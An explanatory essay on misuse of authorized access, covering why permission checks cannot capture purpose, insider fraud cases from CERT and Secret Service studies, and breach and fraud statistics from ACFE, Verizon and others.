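# Misuse of authorized access: what insider abuse and business-logic abuse show about the limits of permissions

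## What a permission check sees and what it leaves out

Authorized misuse is the use of valid access in a way that conflicts with the purpose it was granted for. A billing clerk who may cancel charges cancels one in return for a bribe. A nurse who may open patient records reads a neighbour's. In both cases, the computer applies its access rules correctly, but the rules permit the harmful act. Employers, hospitals, online shops and trading firms have long dealt with such misuse. Similar cases now arise with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, files or payments.

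One common explanation for misuse of authorized access is that permissions cannot capture intent. *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) argues for this view in a study of insiders, people who have or had authorized access to an organization's systems, data or premises. A competing explanation is that the permissions were badly written, and that a better rule would have stopped the clerk and the nurse. How far either explanation holds depends on what information is used to decide whether to allow a request.

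### The check as a function

A permission is a stored rule that lets a given person or program perform a given operation on a given resource. An authorization check is the decision, at the moment a request arrives, whether the permissions allow it. In mathematical terms the check is a function with four inputs and two possible outputs:

check(who asks, which operation, which resource, which circumstances) = allow or deny

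*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a technical standard that lets programs from different makers exchange such requests, uses the same four parts. A request might be for the user alice@example.com to read account 123 at a certain time. The circumstances, such as the time or location, are optional, and the other three parts are required. The answer may include extra information, such as a reason for refusal or a demand for a stronger login, but the decision itself is either true or false.

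Organizations usually write the rules in one of two forms. Under role-based access control, an administrator assigns people to roles such as manager or analyst, and each role carries a fixed set of privileges. Attribute-based access control is more general. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a method that tests attributes of the requester, attributes of the resource and conditions in the environment against a policy. For example, a rule might let all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients, as in one case the guide gives.

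A role is an attribute, so role-based rules are a special case of attribute-based ones. Attribute-based rules are useful because they handle combinations of conditions better. With roles alone, a hospital that wanted to limit access to staff at a certain site with recent privacy training would need a separate role for each combination of site and training status, a problem practitioners call role explosion.

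The cardiology rule mentions a job, a department and a type of record. It does not mention why the nurse practitioner wants the record.

### Two requests with the same inputs

A pharmacist on duty might open a customer's record to fill a prescription or because she is curious about the customer. The terminal, the record and the time of access could be the same in either case.

A function returns one output for any given set of inputs. The two requests have the same four inputs, so the check must return the same result for both. The pharmacy wants to allow the lookup for the prescription and refuse the lookup from curiosity, but no rule that uses only those inputs can do this, however sophisticated it is. The administrator can allow both, which lets the pharmacist look up records out of curiosity, or refuse both, which leaves customers without their medicine.

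Bishop and colleagues make the same point with a hierarchy of policies taken from earlier work by Carlson. The top level is an ideal policy, whose inputs include the user's intent. It allows an invented hospital employee called Yasmin to read medical records for the purpose of treating patients. The next level is the feasible policy, which contains only what a real system can enforce. The system can't enforce a limit on purpose, and it deals with accounts rather than people, so the feasible policy is only that the account "yasmin" may read medical records. If Yasmin reads them to sell the contents to insurance companies, she violates the ideal policy but complies with the feasible one.

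*Walgreen Co. v. Abigail E. Hinchy* (Baker, 2014), an Indiana appeals court decision, describes a real lookup of this kind. In May 2010, a Walgreen pharmacist came to fear that she had caught an infection from a customer's former partner. During her shift she opened the customer's prescription profile in the company's system to look for evidence of the infection, and she opened it again the next day. She later admitted that her reasons were personal. Walgreen gave her a written warning and made her retake a computer course on medical privacy. A jury put the customer's damages at $1.8 million and held Walgreen and the pharmacist jointly responsible for 80% of that. The appeals court upheld the verdict. It wrote that the pharmacist had divulged what she read to the former partner, although she denied telling anyone.

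Walgreen argued that it was not liable for the pharmacist's lookup. The court held that the question belonged to the jury because much of what she did was "of the same general nature as her ordinary job duties", according to the passage reprinted in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Walgreen Co. v. Hinchy* (2014). The ruling concerned an employer's liability, but the same similarity to ordinary work makes such a lookup hard to block with a permission check.

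### Adding inputs, and adding the purpose itself

The argument holds only if the two requests agree on *every* input. Designers choose the inputs, so the obvious reply is to add more. Hu and colleagues say that attribute-based policies are limited only by the language for writing rules and "the richness of the available attributes".

Adding inputs to a permission check can prevent some misuse. A pharmacy could make its system open a profile only when that customer has a prescription waiting. If the Walgreen customer had none waiting on those two days, this rule would have stopped both lookups. But it would also block legitimate ones, since a pharmacist may need a profile to answer a customer's question over the phone or correct an old error, and each exception would need its own input. However many inputs the pharmacy adds, the check can't distinguish a pharmacist who opens a record only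 to fill a prescription from one who has the same prescription to fill but also wants to look for personal reasons.

A more direct way to give a permission check more information is to ask users for their purpose. Computer scientists have worked on such "purpose-aware" policies for years. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) divides enforcement into two tests, whether the user may perform the action on the data for the stated purpose and whether that purpose can be achieved. It also identifies a serious weakness in most such policies, which treat a purpose as a label with no meaning attached.

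A purpose label can be taken from the user's role, so that a physician's requests count as treatment. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) points out that people in a role can do things that do not fit the role's purpose, so this method leaves them free to use the resource for something else. Alternatively, the requester can supply the label. This gives the check a fifth input, but that input is only the requester's word, and a pharmacist who opens a record out of curiosity can still type "treatment".

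In January 2026, Epic, which makes electronic health record software, and several healthcare providers filed a US lawsuit against a company called Health Gorilla and some of its clients, according to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*. The suit concerns national networks through which healthcare providers request patients' records from one another. Epic alleged that the defendants obtained nearly 300,000 records by requesting them for treatment, then used them for other purposes, such as marketing them to lawyers looking for clients. Health Gorilla denies the allegations.

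One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, settled and admitted that its business had consisted of requesting and summarizing medical records and providing them to law firms. It also admitted that it had gained access "by asserting a treatment purpose for those records", according to the filing quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records*. OPEN MINDS's *GuardDog Telehealth Judgment & Permanent Injunction Bar Access To TEFCA, Carequality* reports that a federal court barred the company from the networks on March 20, 2026. After the admission, a co-owner said publicly that GuardDog's services had been for treatment all along and that the patients had signed authorizations. If the purpose of those requests is still open to argument after a lawsuit and a settlement, a computer that had to answer each one on arrival had little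 chance of judging it.

A declared purpose is still of some use, because if it is false, a later reviewer has a specific claim to disprove. Hospitals rely on this when they let staff override a restriction in an emergency, provided they state a reason.

Tschantz and colleagues worked out how much such a reviewer can prove. They define an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. They model the planning as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a score for how well each action serves the purpose. The reviewer works out which plans earn the highest expected total score for the permitted purpose, excludes any with steps that contribute nothing,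 and compares the rest with the log. If none of these plans could have produced the log, the person broke the policy. If at least one could have, the person may have acted for the permitted purpose, but the reviewer cannot tell from the log whether they did.

Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a hospital physician who sends a patient's record to a private practice he owns, which analyses X-rays using a new technique. If he sends the record before taking an X-ray, the transfer can't be for treatment, because the practice has nothing to analyse. If he sends it afterwards, and the analysis might improve the diagnosis, then both treatment and profit could explain the transfer. An audit of this kind can therefore sometimes show that a record was not used for the permitted purpose, but it can never fully establish that it was. The audit also assumes that honest people plan perfectly, so,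 as Tschantz and colleagues concede, some honest staff who plan poorly would come under investigation.

### Three senses of intent

The word "intent" can stand for three different things in these arguments, and it is easy to slide between them.

Authorized misuse is the use of access outside the purpose set by whoever granted it, whatever the user's motive. A pharmacy lets its staff read customers' profiles so that they can dispense medicines safely. The Walgreen pharmacist went outside that purpose, though her motive, fear for her own health, was sympathetic. The physician with the private practice may be greedy, but if he ordered the best test available, he used his access for its intended purpose. Motive affects how much to blame the person and is often evidence of what the person was doing.

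With AI agents, "intent" often means the task the user asked for. In *SoK*, a survey of security research on agents, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent with permission to read email, which it can use to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. The user may have granted that permission for office work in general but asked only for the summary this time. Unlike a motive, a task usually exists as text, so a check could take it as an input, and some newer authorization systems do this.

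### Stolen passwords, extra privileges and honest mistakes

Three other problems often share a heading with authorized misuse, and each has a different remedy.

In another example from Bishop and colleagues, Xander finds Yasmin's password on a note taped to her monitor. He can log in as her and read whatever she can read. The inputs to the check are again identical, and this time the hidden difference is who is logged in. This is a failure of authentication, the step that establishes who is using an account. An organization can strengthen that step with a fingerprint reader or a hardware key, but no comparable device verifies a user's purpose.

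A user may also log in properly and then exploit a software flaw to take control of the whole machine. That user has gained privileges that nobody granted, and repairing the flaw solves the problem. Authorized misuse involves no such flaw, because the software enforces the permissions as they were set.

Honest mistakes are harder to separate out. *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) gives the definition of insider threat used by the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University. The definition covers people who use their access in ways that harm an organization, "either maliciously or unintentionally", so a count of insider incidents based on it includes the employee who discloses a document by accident. This makes sense for someone trying to reduce losses, but authorized misuse is narrower and excludes accidents. The two can be difficult to distinguish from records alone. Bishop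 and colleagues imagine Xander visiting a website that hijacks his account. He may not have known the danger, or he may have gone there deliberately, planning to plead ignorance later. His browsing history would be the same in either case.

### Missing rules, rules that need history, and hidden purposes

When misuse of authorized access gets past a check, there are three possible explanations. One can choose between them by comparing the improper act with the most similar proper act and looking for a fact that differed between the two and that the system held or could have held.

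Sometimes such a fact was available at the time, but nobody had written a rule that used it. This is a **missing rule**. For example, an employee leaves a company, nobody closes the account, and it can still be used to open files. Bishop and colleagues place leftover accounts in the gap between the policy a system could enforce and the policy its administrators configured.

Some misuse can be detected only by a **history-dependent rule**, which takes earlier events into account. For example, if a shopper who has already returned goods requests the cashback on them, the request looks ordinary unless the system connects it with the refund. Gazitt and colleagues note that many authorization systems are stateless, meaning that they keep no memory between requests and rely on the calling program to supply every relevant fact.

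Sometimes no such fact exists, because the proper and improper acts look identical to the system when they are done. This is a case of **hidden purpose**. For example, a pharmacist who opens a patient's record may have a prescription to fill and also be privately curious about the patient.

This sorting takes some judgment. An organization may have been right to leave out a rule it could have written, because the rule would have blocked too much honest work. Bishop and colleagues compare denying insiders necessary access to an attack that shuts the system down. The answer can also depend on how many requests are examined together. Epic alleges in a lawsuit that one of the defendants, RavillaMed, took more than 17,000 patient records from hospitals and clinics that use Epic's software in August 2025 and another 10,000 that October, and sent back far fewer than a practice with real patients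 would. Each request could have looked legitimate on its own, but the pattern looked wrong to Epic. Epic also alleges that the companies expected this scrutiny and fed clinically useless documents into the networks so that they would appear to be treating people.

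## Insider fraud in the Secret Service and CERT case files

In 2002, the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program began the Insider Threat Study, which examined employees who had used their employers' computers to do harm. Its cases are old, but the researchers recorded in detail what each insider did, whose account the insider used and how the employer found out.

The study covered incidents in which a current or former employee or contractor intentionally exceeded or misused authorized access in a way that affected the security of the organization's data, systems or daily business. The incidents also had to have taken place in the United States between 1996 and 2002, in a sector the government classed as critical infrastructure, such as banking, food or public health. The researchers searched news and court databases and the Secret Service's own files, and found 149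 cases. For each case, they used police reports, court records and interviews to answer several hundred questions, working backwards from the harm to when the insider first had the idea.

The Secret Service and CERT published the results in four reports, on banking and finance, on sabotage in all sectors, on information technology and telecommunications, and on government. Every case had reached the press, a court or the Secret Service, and the researchers suspected that many employers don't disclose such incidents. The percentages therefore cover only known cases and don't measure how common insider misuse is. CERT kept collecting cases and had more than 700 by 2016, according to the CERT Division's *Insider Threat* web page.

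### Ordinary commands, and whose account

*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents in banking and finance, involving 26 insiders. Fifteen of the incidents were fraud, four were theft of intellectual property and four were sabotage. In 87% of the incidents, the insiders used simple, legitimate user commands. In 78%, they were authorized users with active accounts.

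The researchers could confirm that the insider had used his or her own username and password in 10 of the 23 incidents (43%). They had this information for only 18 incidents, and the 10 confirmed cases make up 56% of those.

The government report in the *Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues, 2008) covers 36 incidents and 38 insiders. Fraud again made up the majority, with 21 incidents. When the first damage occurred, 85% of the insiders had authorized access, and 58% needed only their own usernames and passwords. Most of the insiders worked in administrative and support jobs, such as data entry clerk, typist and customer service representative.

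Saboteurs were different. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, looked at 49 incidents in which the main goal was to damage an organization or harm a particular person. Only 43% of these insiders had authorized access when they struck. (This is a different measure from the 43% in the banking report, which concerns whose login the insider used.)

| | Banking and finance | Government | Sabotage, all sectors |
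|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 23 | 36 | 49 |
| Had authorized access at the time | 78% | 85% | 43% |
| Used own login | 43% (56% where known) | 58% | 30% |
| Held a technical job | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| Most common motive | Money (81%) | Money (54%) | Revenge (84%) |

The groups overlap a little, since the sabotage report also covers banks and government agencies. The contrast still makes sense, because people who sell favours at work need to keep the jobs that give them access, while people who want revenge have often just lost theirs. Former employees and contractors made up 59% of the saboteurs. In 26% of the sabotage cases, the employer lacked a basic rule and had not disabled the insider's access after they left. In another 31%, the employer had disabled it but the insider got in anyway, for example through a colleague's account or one set up secretly beforehand.

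The government figure of 85% may include insiders who had valid access but broke in somewhere else, so it shouldn't be read as the share of authorized misuse. Kowalski and colleagues also found that gaps in access control contributed to 69% of the insider activity. Some employees had more access than their jobs required, some had kept access from an earlier position, and some could use a colleague's account or computer. This supports the reply that the permissions were badly written in many of these cases. But the sample probably favours that reply, because an insider who borrows a password leaves more evidence for an investigator than one who does a routine task for a bad reason.

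### The employee who cancelled bills

Kowalski and colleagues describe a government employee who, with the help of two coworkers, took payments from property and business owners to lower or cancel what they owed. The scheme ran for 18 months and caused an estimated loss of more than $3 million, almost all of which the agency recovered.

The employee who started the fraud was a customer service representative with limited authority to cancel bills for legitimate reasons. If he used that authority to cancel a bill in exchange for a fee, the request would have the same inputs as one to correct a billing error, so the cancellation would be a pure case of authorized misuse.

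Then a supervisor went on extended sick leave. The representative obtained the supervisor's password and used it to gain wider powers to view and alter bills. From this point the scheme was no longer purely a misuse of authorized access. The supervisor was allowed to make these changes, but the representative was posing as the supervisor, which is a failure of authentication. The agency could have prevented it by suspending the account during the leave. Kowalski and colleagues do not say how many bills, if any, he had cancelled on his own authority by then. The limit on his authority evidently hindered him, since he took the trouble to get around it.

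Later he was promoted to another department and lost his access to the billing computers, so he enlisted a low-level colleague from his old department, who also had limited authority to change bills. This colleague altered accounts on a supervisor's unsecured computer while the supervisor was out of her office. The other colleague recruited customers. The representative used his profits to buy the apartment building he lived in.

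A quality check exposed the scheme when it found 32 unexplained bill alterations above a certain level. An office manager had also reported seeing the representative at a computer terminal when he wasn't supposed to be there.

The agency could have found the missing explanations much sooner. A rule requiring a reason for every large alteration would have blocked those 32 changes as entered. But it would not have stopped the scheme for long, because an employee who takes bribes can type "billing error", just as a curious pharmacist can type "treatment". Someone would still have had to check the stated reason against the customer's file.

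### Insiders who needed no borrowed password

The banking report describes a clearer case, in which two credit union employees were paid to remove negative entries from people's credit reports and add fictitious positive ones. They did this for several months, starting in the fall of 1996. Their normal duties included altering credit reports when the company received new information. The fraud caused losses of more than $215,000.

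Whether a rule could have stopped the employees depends on how the new information arrived. If the credit union logged each incoming notice, its software could have rejected any change without a matching notice. If the same employees took the information by phone and typed it in, the software could not have distinguished a false update from a true one.

In a similar case from the government report, a motor vehicle clerk took fees to issue driver's licenses to people who did not qualify. Each time, she falsely recorded that the applicant had surrendered a valid license from another state. The software based its decision on her entry, so it offered little protection against a dishonest clerk. Querying the other state's records would have given it independent information.

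In another case, a federal supervisor took about $50,000 in bribes over two years to help immigrants seeking residency. He approved almost fifty applications that the agency had previously denied or referred for a court hearing. He used his authorized access to the system but bypassed the standard procedure. A history-dependent rule, which takes earlier decisions into account, could have required a second official to agree before anyone reversed a denial.

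### Separation of duties

Requiring that second official is an example of separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it alone. This practice is central to the guidance in the CERT reports. Fraud then succeeds only if a second person is dishonest, careless or deceived, although the division gives the computer no information about anyone's purpose.

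Kowalski and colleagues describe a city employee who maintained the vendor list, entered purchase requisitions and kept the inventory. He invented a vendor, ordered goods from it and adjusted the inventory to hide that nothing had arrived. The city lost $264,000. Each of these steps was part of his job, and the weakness was that one person was responsible for all of them. If a colleague had counted the stock, the missing goods would have been hard to hide.

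An organization can state such a division as a policy or build it into the software. At one agency that paid for child care, policy allowed only supervisors to add new providers, after a background check, but the software let any user add them. Two employees separately entered relatives as providers, filed false claims for them and split the checks. Each insisted they had not known about the other. Restricting that function to supervisors' accounts would have made both frauds much harder, so this was strictly a case of a missing rule.

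Insiders can get around a two-person check by colluding. A state licensing agency required a clerk to enter each change to a driver's license and a manager to verify it. Two insiders worked together to put their own photographs on other people's licenses, used the licenses to obtain credit cards in the victims' names, and bought cars and other goods worth $255,000. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that the final approver could trace the data back to its source instead of trusting the earlier steps. They concede that this duplicates work and that an organization has to weigh whether it is worthwhile.

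Strict divisions between roles also annoy honest staff. In some of the government incidents, employees had routinely shared passwords to get around role-based access restrictions. This made everyone more productive, but it also let one person act in two roles.

Reviewers need to be independent too. In one of the banking cases, a currency trader hid more than $600 million in losses. The bank had separated trading from auditing on paper, but the trader's supervisor also managed the auditors who checked his trades. When the auditors raised concerns, they were told to stop, for fear that the trader would get frustrated and quit.

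### Departures, logs and time off

Organizations can close many gaps when someone leaves or changes jobs. CERT recommends tracking every account a person can use, including shared ones, so that the organization can shut them all off together. One credit union dismissed a system administrator and disabled his account, but it left his remote access through the firewall open and did not change the main administrative password. He used these to disable the system for three days.

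Transfers are easier to overlook because the person still works for the organization. A claims examiner at a government agency kept privileges from her previous position that gave her access to claims already on file. Her new job gave her legitimate authority to act on established claims. Together, the old and new privileges allowed her to approve more than $600,000 in fraudulent disability payments over two years. An administrator who reviewed either set of privileges separately might have found it reasonable.

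Logs record who did what, but somebody has to read them. A manager in a state lottery's computing department altered a program so that it no longer emailed the security staff when someone changed ticket data. He then turned losing tickets he had bought into winners and collected nearly $63,000 over a year and a half. The lottery's software logged his change to the program, but the lottery had no formal procedure for examining those logs.

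The logs in these studies were more useful for identifying the culprit than for detecting the crime. Randazzo and colleagues found that system logs helped to identify the insider in 17 of the 18 banking incidents for which they had the information. Auditing or monitoring had caught the insider in only 22% of the incidents. They point out that most intrusion detection tools are not designed to catch someone who uses legitimate commands from his or her own account. One insider told them that he had avoided the ends of months, quarters and years, when audits were most likely, which is a good argument for surprise audits.

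Mandatory leave exposes schemes that need constant attention. An employee hiding a theft may have to intercept a complaint or adjust a balance every few days. If the employer requires two weeks off and gives the work to a colleague, the complaint reaches someone who has no reason to bury it. Job rotation has the same effect for longer. In the bill-cancelling case, however, a supervisor's absence created the opportunity for fraud, so employers have to suspend the absent person's account as well as reassign the work.

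### Tips from people who know more than the system

Other people often have evidence of an employee's purpose when a computer may have none. In 85% of the banking incidents, someone besides the insider knew at least part of what was going on. Most of these people were accomplices or stood to benefit, but co-workers knew something in 22% of the incidents. In one government office, a clerk's job gave her access to personal records. Colleagues watched her look up a particular person's marriage license and driver's license, then overheard her passing the details on. Nobody reported her until an investigation had begun.

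A tip line is meant to get such knowledge to someone who can act on it. CERT recommends a formal reporting process that employees know about and can use anonymously, as well as procedures for handling tips from outside. Customers detected 35% of the banking incidents, a larger share than supervisors or computer security staff did.

More recent evidence comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which surveys fraud investigators every two years about cases they have handled. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and the median loss was $104,000. The survey covers any deliberate misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment, so it includes schemes that involve no computer permissions.

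Tips led to the detection of 43% of these frauds. Internal audit came next with 15%, then management review with 13%. No other method, including automated monitoring of transactions, accounted for more than 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition of the survey since 1996, though software for spotting unusual transactions has improved greatly in that time.

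ACFE also asked the investigators for the main weakness that contributed to each fraud. They cited a lack of internal controls in a third of the cases, an override of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. The first figure gives some support to the view that somebody should have written a better rule, but "internal controls" here covers reviews and reconciliations as well as permissions. Overrides are a different problem, because the person overriding the control is often a manager whose job includes the power to make exceptions.

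### Smaller losses and what they prove

For each of 18 anti-fraud controls, ACFE compared victims that had the control with victims that lacked it. All 18 were associated with a lower median loss. Six of them are below.

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
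| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |

Surprise audits may well reduce fraud losses, since a fraud that ends after eight months usually costs less than one that runs for sixteen. But for several reasons, these figures can't establish that audits reduce losses, let alone halve them.

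The survey included only organizations that had been victims of fraud. If mandatory vacations deter most would-be thieves, the firms where they prevented fraud are missing from the data. The comparison can therefore show how large the fraud was where a control had failed to prevent it, but not whether the control prevents fraud.

The survey also leaves out undiscovered frauds. Suppose two companies each suffer three frauds, of $20,000, $60,000 and $200,000. One monitors its data closely and finds all three, so its median loss is $60,000. The other finds only the largest, so its median is $200,000. Monitoring appears to have cut losses by 70%, although both companies lost the same amount.

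Other differences between organizations may also explain the lower losses. Victims with a code of conduct had half the median loss of those without one, the same reduction as for surprise audits. A document is unlikely to have the same effect as an unannounced visit from an auditor. More likely, organizations without even a code of conduct tend to be badly run in other ways. Organizations also tend to adopt several controls together, so comparing controls one at a time can't separate their effects. Larger organizations were more likely to have a hotline (85% of those with at least 100 employees, against 24% of smaller ones), and the smallest organizations had the highest median loss, though not by much.

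ACFE overstates how much fraud awareness training increases tips. It reports that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who did so had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organizations trained their employees, so one would expect about two thirds of the tips to come from trained employees even if training made no difference. Any effect in these data is much smaller than a doubling.

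The survey makes no such comparison for separation of duties, which is not among the 18 controls. The closest evidence is that the median loss was $55,000 for frauds by one person and $324,000 for frauds by three or more. The difference could arise because accomplices can defeat controls that would stop one person, or because large frauds take more people to carry out.

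## How often data breaches involve misuse of legitimate access

The CERT files and ACFE's survey cover only insider misuse and fraud, so they can't show how common misuse is compared with other security problems. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is one of the largest collections that also includes outside attacks. Verizon, a US telecommunications company that also investigates breaches for paying clients, pools its own cases with records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, insurers and law enforcement agencies. The report covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025.

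Verizon defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorized party. The government employee who cancelled bills in exchange for bribes altered records but may have disclosed nothing, in which case his fraud would count as an incident but not a breach. Breach figures therefore leave out a good deal of insider fraud.

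### Misuse, hacking and error

Verizon sorts breaches into patterns, one of which is "Privilege Misuse". The underlying definition comes from VERIS, the vocabulary that Verizon's contributors use to describe incidents. The *Threat Actions* section of its documentation defines misuse as the use of an organization's resources or privileges "for any purpose or manner contrary to that which was intended", whether or not the person is malicious. In hacking, by contrast, the attacker obtains the access illegitimately.

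Errors are inadvertent, as when an employee sends a customer list to the wrong address. If she deliberately sends it to her private address against company policy, she has committed misuse, even if she meant no harm.

This definition is close to authorized misuse, but the word "manner" makes it wider. It also covers an employee who takes files home in a forbidden way, even if she uses them for her employer's work.

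Verizon recorded 1,141 incidents of privilege misuse in the 2026 edition of its Data Breach Investigations Report, of which 766 were breaches. That is 3.4% of the 22,624 breaches in the dataset. Errors caused 1,750 breaches, more than twice as many. The most common errors were sending data to the wrong recipient, setting up a data store without proper access controls, and losing things.

### Why the share fell by more than half

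Two years earlier, misuse accounted for about 8% of breaches. The table combines the 2026 figures with figures from Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) and *Privilege Misuse*, a chapter of the 2024 edition. The totals for 2024 come from Verizon (2025).

| Edition | Misuse incidents | Misuse breaches | All breaches | Misuse as a share of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 897 | 854 | 10,626 | 8.0% |
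| 2025 | 825 | 757 | 12,195 | 6.2% |
| 2026 | 1,141 | 766 | 22,624 | 3.4% |

Between the last two editions, the number of misuse breaches hardly changed, but the total nearly doubled. Verizon says it added contributors and expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware gangs and on major extortion and espionage campaigns. These attacks come mostly from outsiders, so including more of them raises the total without adding much misuse. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the 766 misuse breaches would have been 6.3% of it, about the same share as the year before.

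The decline also disappears if one counts incidents instead of breaches. Misuse made up 2.9% of all incidents in the 2024 edition, 3.7% in 2025 and roughly 3.7% in 2026. Those figures don't show much either, since the totals include thousands of attacks that only flood a website with traffic, and the number of these varies from year to year.

Verizon attributes part of the decline to changes in who contributes data and in how well those contributors can detect malicious insiders. The recorded motives changed even more sharply than the share of breaches involving misuse. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, financial motives fell from 89% to 33% of misuse breaches, while convenience rose from 2% to 60%. Espionage, which here includes taking data to a competitor, fell from 46% in 2024 to 10% in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

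If the percentages apply to all the misuse breaches, the number with a financial motive fell from about 670 to about 250 between the last two editions. Employees are unlikely to have changed this much in a year. More plausibly, different contributors reported different kinds of cases, or classified them differently. The two editions may therefore cover quite different sets of cases, even though their counts of misuse breaches are nearly the same.

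There is even less information about who these insiders were. Ordinary end users made up 54%, and the rest included developers, system administrators and managers. But that figure comes from only 89 breaches, about one in nine of the misuse breaches in the 2026 edition. Even if the 89 were a random sample, the true share of end users could be anywhere from about 44% to 64%. The sample probably wasn't random, since some contributors are likely to record job titles more often than others.

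### Employees who want to get their work done

Verizon's example of convenience as a motive is an employee who emails company data to a personal account so she can work from home. She breaks the data-handling policy and causes a breach, but she is trying to finish her work.

Whether this is authorized misuse depends on how the employer defined the purpose of her access. If the purpose was to do her job, she kept to it but broke a rule about how to do the work. Excluding all the convenience cases would leave about 300 misuse breaches, or 1.4% of the total, again assuming that the 60% applies to every misuse breach.

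The motive also affects which safeguards are likely to work. A clerk who takes bribes has reason to fear a surprise audit, but an employee who emails herself a spreadsheet may not think she has anything to hide, and her colleagues may do it too. The same may be true of the government employees in the CERT case files who shared passwords to get around role restrictions.

Mail software can check the recipient's address, so the employer could stop some of this with a rule that blocks attachments to personal accounts. Without that rule, the breach is a case of a missing rule. But the rule would also block messages to customers who use personal addresses, and an employee with a deadline might copy the file to a memory stick instead. Giving her a secure way to work from home removes the reason for the violation.

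Employees also use AI chatbots as a shortcut. Verizon found that 67% of the people who used AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts. Among the events that data loss prevention software flagged as non-malicious, use of unauthorized AI services was the third most common type, and the data sent to them was most often source code. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, in which 43% said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employers' knowledge. Not every such disclosure would meet Verizon's definition of a breach, but if the poll is roughly right, the few hundred convenience breaches in Verizon's data are a tiny fraction of the misuse that occurs for convenience.

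### Three denominators

Misuse made up 3.4% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 data. Among breaches that insiders caused through misuse or error, its share was about 30%. Both figures count the same 766 misuse breaches, and the second is larger only because its total leaves out most outside attacks.

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) attributes 27% of insider incidents to malicious insiders, 53% to negligent employees, and 20% to outsiders using stolen credentials. Excluding the stolen-credential incidents, the malicious share is about a third. These figures are close to Verizon's 30% partly by coincidence, because Ponemon counts failure to follow data-protection policies as negligence. Ponemon would probably classify an employee emailing files home as negligence, while Verizon would probably classify it as misuse.

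A third measure is the share of organizations that had any insider incident. CERT and its partners asked US organizations about this in an annual survey, and Osterritter reports that between 34% and 55% said they had one in each survey from 2004 to 2017. According to the CERT Division of the SEI's *2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017), about 400 organizations took part each year, with between fewer than 100 and more than 10,000 employees.

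These percentages are at least ten times Verizon's 3.4%, but the figures can all be correct. Suppose 100 organizations suffer ten breaches each in a year, and 34 of those 1,000 breaches are insider misuse, each at a different organization. Misuse then makes up 3.4% of the breaches, but 34% of the organizations have experienced it. The more breaches an organization suffers, the more likely it is that at least one involves an insider.

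The survey also relied on respondents' reports about their own organizations and did not require an insider incident to involve a confirmed disclosure of data. CERT also counts unintentional acts, which Verizon would mostly classify as errors.

Even surveys that measure the share of organizations affected can disagree widely. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, only 1% of businesses reported unauthorized access to files or networks by staff in the previous 12 months, compared with 6% of large businesses. Small firms have fewer employees who could misuse access and fewer means of noticing misuse. The wording may matter too, because the survey asked about "unauthorised" access, and a manager might reasonably answer no if an employee had permission to open a file but did so for a bad reason.

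At the other extreme, Gurucul's *2026 Insider Risk Report* (2026) found in a survey of 725 IT and security professionals that 90% of organizations had at least one insider incident in 12 months. Gurucul sells software for detecting insider threats, so it benefits if potential customers think the problem is nearly universal. The consulting firm PwC, which also sells advice on the subject, found a much lower rate, 33%, among the clients it surveyed for *Insider risk* (2026).

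A sponsor's commercial interest can influence whom a survey asks and what it counts, though it doesn't make the survey wrong. DTEX, another company that sells insider-risk products, sponsored Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), and its page for the report advertises savings of $8.2 million for companies with an insider risk program. Ponemon interviewed people only at organizations that had already experienced a material insider event, so the results can't show how many organizations have one.

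### Misuse that nobody records

These sources include only breaches that someone noticed. Ransomware, which was present in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, is hard to miss because the attackers demand money and often publish their victims' names. When an employee copies a customer list using her own login, nothing comparable alerts her employer. The 2024 chapter warns that such a theft "may have already happened" to employers who don't know how they would detect it.

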